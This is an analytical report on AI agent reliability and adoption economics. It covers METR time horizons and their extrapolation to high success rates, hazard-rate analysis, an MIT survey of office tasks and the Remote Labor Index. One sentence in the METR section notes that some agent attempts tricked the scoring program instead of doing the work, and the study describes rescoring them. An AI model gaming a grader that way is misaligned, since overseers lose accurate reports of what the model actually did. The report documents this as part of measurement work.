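The detailed metrics are more useful for that calculation. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives the model 0.72 for telling its successes from its failures. This means that, for a randomly chosen success and failure, the model was more confident in the success 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A firm could use the model's confidence to decide what to check first, but many failures would get through if it checked only the low-confidence cases. The model also broke a rule in about 6% of cases,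 and those cases averaged 0.6 for severity, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high.

### Objections to the reliability findings

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the study but doubted whether equal weights suit every use. A bank, for example, would care far more about harmful errors than about variable running costs. The reviewer added that both tests are general-purpose, that models are known to report their own confidence badly, and that the AI judge may itself be unreliable. If the twelve metrics rise and fall together, the overall score may count the same thing twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and say they tried only one agent set-up per test. Products such as Claude Code, which they plan to test, might do better or worse.

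Kapoor and Narayanan already held that AI would spread slowly, and a finding of slow progress supports that view. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a post about the February preprint, that they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations could not influence the choice. They call the findings tentative, but suggest that the gap between capability and reliability may help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects.

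They also discuss whether reliability would still matter if average success became high enough. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and a 99% success rate might be tolerable however erratic the failures were. They answer that agents working alone where the stakes are high need a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that current kinds of agent are on track to reach it.

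Reliability may be improving fast enough, though more slowly than success rates. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The three authors do not expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. This is a judgement that the study's data cannot confirm.

A more serious problem with using the study to predict adoption is that the reliability score leaves out much of what makes an agent profitable. In the example with perfect $15 checks, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% lowers the average cost from $70 to $40, even if consistency does not improve. Rabanser and colleagues make a related point about coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because people review the assistants' code. The study's finding is therefore moderate evidence that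 agents will be slow to start working unattended, but weak evidence about work that people can check cheaply.

### Whether crossing a threshold makes adoption jump

A firm's decision about whether to use an agent for one kind of task can change quickly. For the unchecked task where a mistake costs $10,000, an agent with a 98% success rate costs $205 on average, about twice as much as the person. At 99.5% it costs $55, about half as much as the person. If the failure rate halves every year, the agent improves from 98% to 99.5% in two years, and a firm that looked only at its own use of agents would see no change for most of that time.

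Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a general version of this argument in an essay about horses. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, yet horses were unaffected for the first 120, according to *step changes from steady progress*, a note on the essay. Steady improvement changes few outcomes while a technology is far behind a rival that isn't improving, because the rival still wins almost every time. When the two are nearly equal, each further improvement changes many outcomes. People who have watched the technology slowly catch up tend to assume at that point that they have just as long left.

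This is a good reason not to treat flat adoption figures as evidence of slow change. It is less useful for predicting how long the changeover will take once it starts. An engine that improves 20% a decade takes about 22 years to go from 20% worse than a horse to 20% better. That is short compared with two centuries, but gradual for someone who needs four years to retrain.

The crossing takes longer still if different tasks have different thresholds. For unchecked work, the agent pays once its failure rate falls below (H − a)/M. Each halving of the failure rate therefore doubles the most expensive mistake that a firm can tolerate. Suppose that mistakes range in cost from M₁ to M₂, with as many tasks between $1,000 and $2,000, say, as between $10,000 and $20,000. If the failure rate halves every h years and firms switch as soon as it pays, the time from 10% to 90% of these tasks is

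T = 0.8 × h × log₂(M₂ / M₁)

In a hypothetical case where the most expensive mistakes cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest and the failure rate halves every year, T is 10.6 years, even though each task switches overnight. If the most expensive mistakes cost only ten times as much as the cheapest, T is 2.7 years. If the failure rate halves every four months instead, these times fall to 3.5 years and about 11 months.

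Varied reliability thresholds therefore spread adoption out over time, but it could still be rapid. Much depends on whether failure rates keep halving at a steady pace. Expecting each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, to be as hard as the last assumes that they do.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, describe the same idea without assuming a particular range of costs. For each task, they subtract the costs of failure, time and interruptions from the value of success. The ceiling on adoption is the share of tasks for which the result is positive. Part of their supporting data is synthetic, but the definition does not depend on it. As agents improve, this ceiling, K in the logistic curve for adoption, would rise gradually if tasks' thresholds are spread out and suddenly if many tasks have nearly the same threshold.

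Firms also respond at different speeds. Some will have to wait for a contract to end or for an insurer to agree. If an agent became worthwhile for every firm on the same day, and half of the remaining firms adopted it each year, adoption would take 3.2 years to go from 10% to 90%.

Other forces make different firms and tasks reach the required reliability at closer to the same time. Many firms use the same few models, so a new release can raise success rates across an industry at once. Success rates can also jump because errors compound across steps. If an agent gets each of 19 steps right 99.9% of the time and a 20th step right 60% of the time, it completes 59% of tasks. Fixing that step raises the completion rate to 98%.

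Employment may fall abruptly even where costs change gradually. In the example with $1,000 mistakes, using the agent at a 98.3% success rate costs about $22 a task with or without checks. With checks, most of that $22 pays a person to check and redo the work. Above that rate, the firm has a reason to stop checking. The reviewer's job would then disappear, even though the firm's saving would grow only gradually as the agent became more reliable.

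Someone tracking agents for a particular kind of work should therefore estimate the cost of a check and the cost of a mistake before choosing which success rate to watch. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates. Both rates are well above the threshold for the checked task in the example and well below the thresholds for the unchecked tasks.

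## Reading time horizons at high success rates

A firm that needs an agent to succeed 90.5% or 99.05% of the time has to extrapolate from METR's 50% and 80% time horizons, and the result depends heavily on how the firm assumes success rates fall as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to express AI capability in human terms. They found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

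The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the project. A new hire could therefore do a two-hour task in two hours, while someone familiar with the code might need much less.

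METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the second version of the task suite in January, lists 228 tasks, including 31 that should take a person at least eight hours. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

The agent then attempts each task several times. METR now runs six attempts per task, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists about eight for earlier models. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

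Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length. Write P(t) for the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h for the 50% horizon, and β for the slope:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. With a larger β, success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

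### Horizons at other success rates

Rearranging the curve gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80%, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the two published horizons are enough to find the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(h / t₈₀)

On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The slope is therefore 1.386/2.371, or about 0.585. At 99%, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so the formula gives a horizon of 289 × (1/99)^1.71 = 0.11 minutes, or about seven seconds.

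A different curve gives a very different answer. Suppose the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given that it has not failed yet, is constant and the same for every task. The probability of success then halves with every extra 289 minutes of task length, so P(t) = 2^(−t/289), which passes through the same 50% point.

| Success rate | Horizon on the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant hazard rate |
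|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours | 11 hours |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The 99% figures are extrapolated rather than measured, and small changes in the inputs move them a lot. On the newer suite, METR's figures for Opus 4.5 were 320 minutes at 50% and apparently about 42 minutes at 80%, which puts the 99% horizon at 23 seconds instead of seven. A Weibull curve, a standard formula for failure times that lets the hazard rise or fall, gives 2.5 seconds at 99% when it exactly matches the logistic curve at 50% and 80% on the original suite. The 20% figure on the logistic curve is also an extrapolation, since the longest tasks in the original suite took 16 hours.

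METR does not publish 99% horizons. According to a METR note, measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of tasks broken or unfair. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. On the logistic curve, all horizons grow at the same rate as long as the slope, β, stays the same. But if β rose from 0.585 to 0.7 while the 50% horizon stayed at 289 minutes, the 80% horizon would rise from 27 to 40 minutes and the 99% horizon from 7 to 24 seconds. An agent could become much more dependable on short tasks without any change in the 50% horizon, METR's headline figure.

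### The 80% series so far

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Original | 56 min | about 15 min | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Original | 173 min | 32 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Original | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured again | 1.1 | 320 min | about 42 min | 0.13 |
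| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | 1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours rather than METR's 3 hours 6 minutes. The difference is well within the usual error.

At the end of 2025, the 80% series seemed to favour gradual change. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew fivefold in nine months, doubling in just under four months. The 80% horizon grew more slowly, at a pace that would have taken about 11 months to double. Mythos Preview then reached more than three hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold in about 14 months, doubling roughly every four months. This is only a rough check, because the comparison spans two suites and METR corrected a fitting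 error in March 2026. Still, within half a year it was clear that the slow growth had not been a lasting limit on reliability.

The flat stretch may partly have been an artefact of how the curve is fitted. METR warns in its note that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If a new model improves on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model hasn't got worse at short tasks.

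Task difficulty also grows unevenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the rise to 3 hours 6 minutes is more impressive than an equal multiple below half an hour. Horizons below half an hour are also fragile, because where success hardly varies with length, a small change in success moves the 80% point a long way.

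### The suite's ceiling

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent completes and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added Mythos Preview, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

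The 80% horizon can rise further before the suite can no longer measure it well, because the suite contains many tasks of around three hours. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach 16 hours in early 2027. But the same logistic fit determines both horizons, so the scarcity of long tasks and the poor measurement of their durations already affect the 80% horizon.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially,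 but models remain weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons measured on different task suites are not directly comparable. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, partly because the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. It is safer to compare models that METR has measured on the same suite.

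If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's level, it will reach roughly 12 hours by the end of 2026. Another estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Naam reports that each gain of about five points on this index has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon, and the gaps he calculates imply a horizon of roughly nine hours for recent models. Both estimates are far below the path in *AI 2027*, which on Naam's reading has AI completing tasks that take months by this point. They still imply very fast growth over a planning period of several years.

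### Whether the risk of failure falls during a task

When a firm should check on an agent doing a six-hour task depends on whether the hazard rate falls or rises during the task. If it falls, so that most failures happen near the start, one early check may be enough, but if it rises because small errors build up, the later hours need more attention.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest answer, that each agent has a constant hazard rate. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and its 80% horizon would always be 32% of its 50% horizon. He thought this explained METR's early data well. In February 2026 he revised his view and concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". For Opus 4.5, his earlier model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR's fit gives 27 minutes.

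The revision drew on fits of Weibull curves, whose shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and lower when the hazard falls over time. Fergus Hamilton had found values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models. Taken at face value, this means that people who get through the first part of a long task are especially likely to finish it.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) recounts this history and argues that horizon curves cannot support Ord's conclusion. The curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks rather than following an agent through one task, so differences between tasks can look like a falling hazard.

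Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds at 49% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared one half-life, it would succeed at about 24% of four-hour tasks. It actually succeeds at 42%, because by two hours it is already failing nearly all the tasks with the short half-life, and extra length has little effect on the others. The combined curve therefore makes the agent look less likely to fail the longer it works, although its hazard never changes during any task.

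Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves a stronger result about the logistic curve. When β is at most 1, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. Falling hazards could also produce it when β is below 1, and rising hazards could produce it at any value of β. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

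Repeated attempts at the same task do help. With a constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task expose the agent to as much risk as one attempt at an equally difficult two-hour task. The chance that both attempts succeed should therefore equal the chance of success on tasks twice as long. In Zhao's model, the hazard builds up in proportion to t^k, where k is below 1 if the hazard falls within a task and above 1 if it rises. The chance that two attempts both succeed is

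P₂(t) = P(2^(1/k) × t)

On Opus 4.5's curve, a single attempt at a 289-minute task succeeds half the time. The chance that two attempts at such a task both succeed would be 40% if the hazard is constant within each task, 45% if it rises in proportion to time spent, and 33% if it falls as steeply as the curve allows.

Zhao applied the test to METR's published records of individual attempts and found no good evidence that hazards fall within tasks. In the original release, hazards appeared to rise for all five of the most capable models, even in comparisons limited to attempts from different batches. Results from the newer release are less clear. Only five of its ten most capable models had enough data for that comparison, and hazards appeared to rise for three of them. In a separate analysis of all pairs of attempts, limited to tasks that people had completed, none of the ten models clearly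 showed rising hazards.

These results depend on assumptions that researchers cannot test with the data. One is that difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones. A value of k above 1 might also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs, without errors building up. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths. AI assistants did much of the preprint's mathematics and code, which the author reports having checked, and independent replication would be valuable. METR's curve seems to show a falling hazard, but that is not yet a good reason to reduce checks late in a task.

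Repeated attempts also measure dependability directly. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. On average across models, this length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about 17 times shorter for an agent with Opus 4.5's slope. The much smaller observed gap fits earlier evidence that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

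### How wrong the 80% horizons may be

In February 2026 Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He used a method from educational testing that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Unlike METR's statistical model, his explicitly allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

This gives two definitions of an 80% horizon, one for a task of typical difficulty for its length and one for a task drawn at random. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task, 95% on an easier one and 20% on a harder one. Its average across the three is 65%, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%. A firm that cannot sort its tasks by difficulty in advance needs the horizon for random tasks.

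Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by about an order of magnitude.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks. At one hour, for example, the curve is fitted to every attempt at every task of about that length, so the result is closer to Moss's random-task definition. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to say METR measured typical tasks, but doubted that its method matched either definition exactly.

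The statistician Alexander Barry, who works with METR, agreed that the horizon for random tasks is the right one. But his own statistical model gave 80% horizons for recent leading AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both estimated and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the time people actually took.

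METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) examined such errors. Noisy task lengths tend to make 80% horizons too short and the most capable models' 50% horizons too long. Correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from 0 to 50% was hard to rule out. Under one approach, the best models' 50% horizons would fall by about 30%, with a range from 0 to 60%. These results and Kwa's reply make a tenfold exaggeration at 80% unlikely, but a twofold error in either direction would not be surprising.

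Moss's finding about growth has held up better. He fitted four curves to the rise in ability over time. Horizons grow exponentially in one, growth can speed up in two, and the fourth levels off. All four fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The dates below are his average estimates for when the 80% horizon reaches one month.

| Growth of ability over time | Tasks of typical difficulty | Random tasks |
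|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth in horizons) | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law (flexible) | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Kwa pointed out that METR has data going back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would fit the earlier years badly. Moss then included the older models and found that the overall results barely changed. METR has argued that exponential growth fits its early data much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and that there is no sign yet of a slowdown that could be used to estimate a ceiling.

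The dispute about takeoff depends partly on whether growth in time horizons accelerates. According to METR's note, changing a single parameter for how horizon growth accelerates in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Horizon data can show that progress has been fast so far, but they are weak evidence about whether it will speed up.

### From software to other work

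METR's horizons apply to software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the approach to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew broadly exponentially in these areas too. Horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble interpreting the screen. If that gap still held, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in software would correspond to a horizon of about two to five minutes for visual computer use, such as clicking through an office program.

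For some work, task length may not help predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with model success rates. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so longer jobs apparently weren't harder for the models.

Tasks that a program can score are also cleaner than most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

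Naam makes the same point with data from AI companies. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. The horizon he derives from the capabilities index is 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. METR expected some gap because experts who know a project can work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but it did not expect one this large. Success rates on real tasks are low, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

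### What to infer from a change in the horizons

A rising 80% horizon is good evidence that agents can take on longer software tasks if someone can easily catch the one attempt in five that fails. It is not evidence that a firm can stop checking the work, because the 99% horizon could rise more slowly or not at all.

The doubling time also helps to distinguish gradual from abrupt change. The earlier formula for tasks with different costs of mistakes also works for software tasks of different lengths, spread in the same way from L₁ to L₂, if firms hand over each task once the 80% horizon passes it. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time from 10% to 90% of tasks is

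T = 0.8 × d × log₂(L₂ / L₁)

In a hypothetical case where tasks take from ten minutes to one working month (167 hours), T is 2.7 years if the horizon doubles every four months, 4.7 years if it doubles every seven, and 8 years if it doubles every twelve. For someone who needs four years to retrain, the change is abrupt if the horizon doubles in less than about six months. Real adoption would be slower, because firms take time to respond and some tasks need more than 80% reliability.

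Estimating that doubling time takes about a year of results from one suite, and a single launch is weak evidence. Error bars on time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. After six months, a four-month doubling time produces a 2.8-fold rise and an eight-month one a 1.7-fold rise, which are hard to tell apart. After a year, the rises are eightfold and 2.8-fold, which are easier to distinguish.

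The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon equals 4^(−1/β) on the logistic curve, so it depends only on the slope, β. A rising ratio suggests that agents are becoming dependable on shorter tasks faster than they are becoming able to do longer ones, and it implies that the 90% and 99% horizons are growing even faster. This would favour earlier use without checks. A falling ratio suggests that agents are completing more long tasks but still making mistakes on short ones, so firms would still need reviewers.

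But the ratio is easily distorted. For Opus 4.5 it was 0.09 on one suite and 0.13 on the other. In March, METR considered corrections for noisy task lengths that would raise the 80% horizon by 20% and lower the 50% horizon by 30%. Together they would raise the ratio by about 70%. A 50% horizon above 16 hours is too uncertain to give a useful ratio. A change of less than a factor of two is therefore weak evidence about reliability, especially if it comes from one model.

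The ratio also doesn't establish how risk changes during a task. In Zhao's model, a ratio of 1/4 or less is compatible with both constant hazards and hazards that rise within tasks. A ratio above 1/4 would imply rising hazards only if the true curve is logistic. That condition matters because a single constant hazard shared by all tasks gives a ratio of 0.32.

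## Checking benchmark reliability against paid work

METR's time horizons come from self-contained tasks that a program can score. Paid work is rarely like that, and a model can do very well on one and badly on the other. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Epoch AI later gave some of its own staff's work to six models, including a newer version of that one, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

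### What a tidy test leaves out

When the best time horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked in an essay why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less time than that. A model can write a plausible reply to a job offer, but it lacks information about whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. Following up on a project may depend on what two people said over lunch. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations would be difficult, and many people would object.

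Benchmark prompts normally contain all the information an agent needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds on 95% of such prompts, but that 30% of a firm's real requests lack an important fact, which the agent guesses correctly half the time. Its success rate at work is then about 81%, well below the 90.5% threshold for unchecked work where a mistake costs $1,000, even though its benchmark result is above that threshold.

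People can fill these gaps while the agent works, but then its success rate no longer shows what it can do alone. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. If agents succeeded on, say, 40% of such tasks, they would complete fewer than 20% unaided. An intervention might be a one-line answer or an hour of repairs, so a firm also needs to count the time people spend helping.

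### Office tasks judged by experienced workers

The broadest evidence on everyday written work comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026). They ask whether AI improves on most tasks together (a rising tide) or goes abruptly from failure to success on one narrow set of tasks after another (crashing waves).

The researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 where it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned these into scenarios of about 150 words, each with all the necessary information and a request for a written answer. The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

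The judges were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that a scenario was realistic and representative, then rated five answers without knowing that AI had written them. The July 2026 revision of the study uses 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks. The median task takes a person 2.75 hours, by the workers' estimates.

Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and needs no edits. The researchers call this minimally sufficient quality and use it as their main standard. Across all models, 60% of answers met it.

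Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. Making a task ten times as long lowers success by about 6.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. Half of the 22 job families showed no statistically clear relation between task length and success.

Progress was steady, with the best models succeeding on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The task length at which models reached a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

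These two figures are compatible because the curve is so flat that a small rise in success greatly lengthens the horizons. The curve for all 41 models together puts the 50% horizon at roughly 100 hours and the 80% horizon at about three seconds, so neither horizon is very informative about what the models can do. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

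They project that, if the trend continues, the best models will succeed on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They expect near-perfect success at the level of an average worker by about 2035. They regard these projections as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in hardware and algorithms may slow. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so the data cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

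### What the standard and the choice of tasks do to the result

A stricter standard lowers the results considerably. 49.7% of answers were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The projections for 2030 fall much less, to 85–96% for average quality and 78–91% for superior quality, because the fitted curves have several years to rise.

Even the strictest rating is a worker's opinion of how a hypothetical manager would judge the answer. Nobody in the survey had to send the answer to a customer or face the consequences of a mistake in it. A worker may also miss an error that would be discovered a month later.

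The choice of tasks probably raises the success rate too. GPT-4 removed more than a third of O\*NET's tasks, mainly those it classified as gaining little from language models. The remaining scenarios need no files, software or follow-up questions. Mertens and colleagues say that their results do not cover all human work and that supplying the same information in a real firm may be difficult or costly.

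The scenarios may also partly explain why the slope is flat. A worker might spend most of a ten-hour task finding facts that the scenario supplies in 150 words, leaving the model with little more to do than on a one-hour task. The researchers argue that their word limit should instead have made the slope steeper by holding models back on long tasks. They also considered whether workers had misjudged how long tasks take. To explain the whole difference from METR's much steeper slope, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.

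In the MIT survey, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, barely steeper than the overall 0.27, whereas METR's original data gave 1.08 on the same scale. This suggests that the difference comes from the kind of output the tests require, and not simply from whether the work is software. A small flaw that would be acceptable in a written answer can stop a program from working.

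### Why the slope bears on abruptness

The slope of METR's curve, β, also determines how much a longer horizon raises success on any one task. Mertens and colleagues measure slope per tenfold increase in task length, so their slope of 0.27 corresponds to a β of about 0.12. Their slope for METR's data corresponds to a β of about 0.47.

If a task is four times as long as an agent's current 50% horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon would match the task's length in eight months and reach four times its length in 16 months.

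| Slope β | Success at first | After one fourfold rise | After two fourfold rises | Time for one task to go from 10% to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (hypothetical) | 11% | 50% | 89% | 1.4 years |
| 0.585 (Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite) | 31% | 50% | 69% | 3.6 years |
| 0.3 (hypothetical) | 40% | 50% | 60% | 7 years |
| 0.12 (MIT survey) | 46% | 50% | 54% | 18 years |

With a slope of 1.5, someone who does this kind of task would see the agent go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in little more than a year. The same growth in the horizon would be hard to notice if the slope were 0.3.

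The last column follows from the odds of success, p/(1 − p). Each doubling of the horizon raises the logarithm of the odds by β ln 2. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of ln 81, so if the horizon doubles every d months, the time in months is

T = ln(81) × d / (β ln 2) ≈ 6.3 × d / β

At the MIT survey's doubling time of 2.7 months, T is about 12 years. So a horizon can double faster than METR's even when change on each task is much slower, and comparing doubling times without also comparing slopes is misleading.

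In the earlier example, an agent breaks even at a 20% success rate on checked work and at 90.5% on unchecked work where each mistake costs $1,000. Going from the first rate to the second would take about ten years at the MIT survey's pace, or three years with Opus 4.5's slope and a four-month doubling time.

But a flat slope also means that short and long tasks pass any given success rate at nearly the same time. If tasks range from ten minutes to one working month, as in the earlier example, and the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, the share of tasks passing that rate rises from 10% to 90% in 1.8 years, compared with 2.7 years for a four-month doubling time. If most firms needed the same success rate, they could hand over short and long tasks at almost the same time, after years of slowly rising success rates.

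Mertens and colleagues conclude that a rising tide, in which AI improves gradually, is less likely to surprise individual workers. This inference is reasonable for AI's abilities but less secure for jobs, because employers may respond when AI reaches a threshold rather than to each small improvement.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a much harder test. The researchers bought past projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some from other sources. The 240 projects include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. Each has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

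Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the agent succeeded. The agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, simple images, reports and web graphics that they could produce by writing code.

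In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, dates the jump to July and gives the top score as 16.1%, slightly above the current figure. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no model newer than Fable 5, so it omits the best models on sale.

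With 240 projects, Fable 5's score has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The rise from 2.5% is too large to be chance, but part of it may come from changes in the test. The budget for each project has risen from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Agents also get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises drafts until it approves them or the money runs out. This setup is closer to how a firm would use an agent, but it makes comparisons with the launch scores less reliable.

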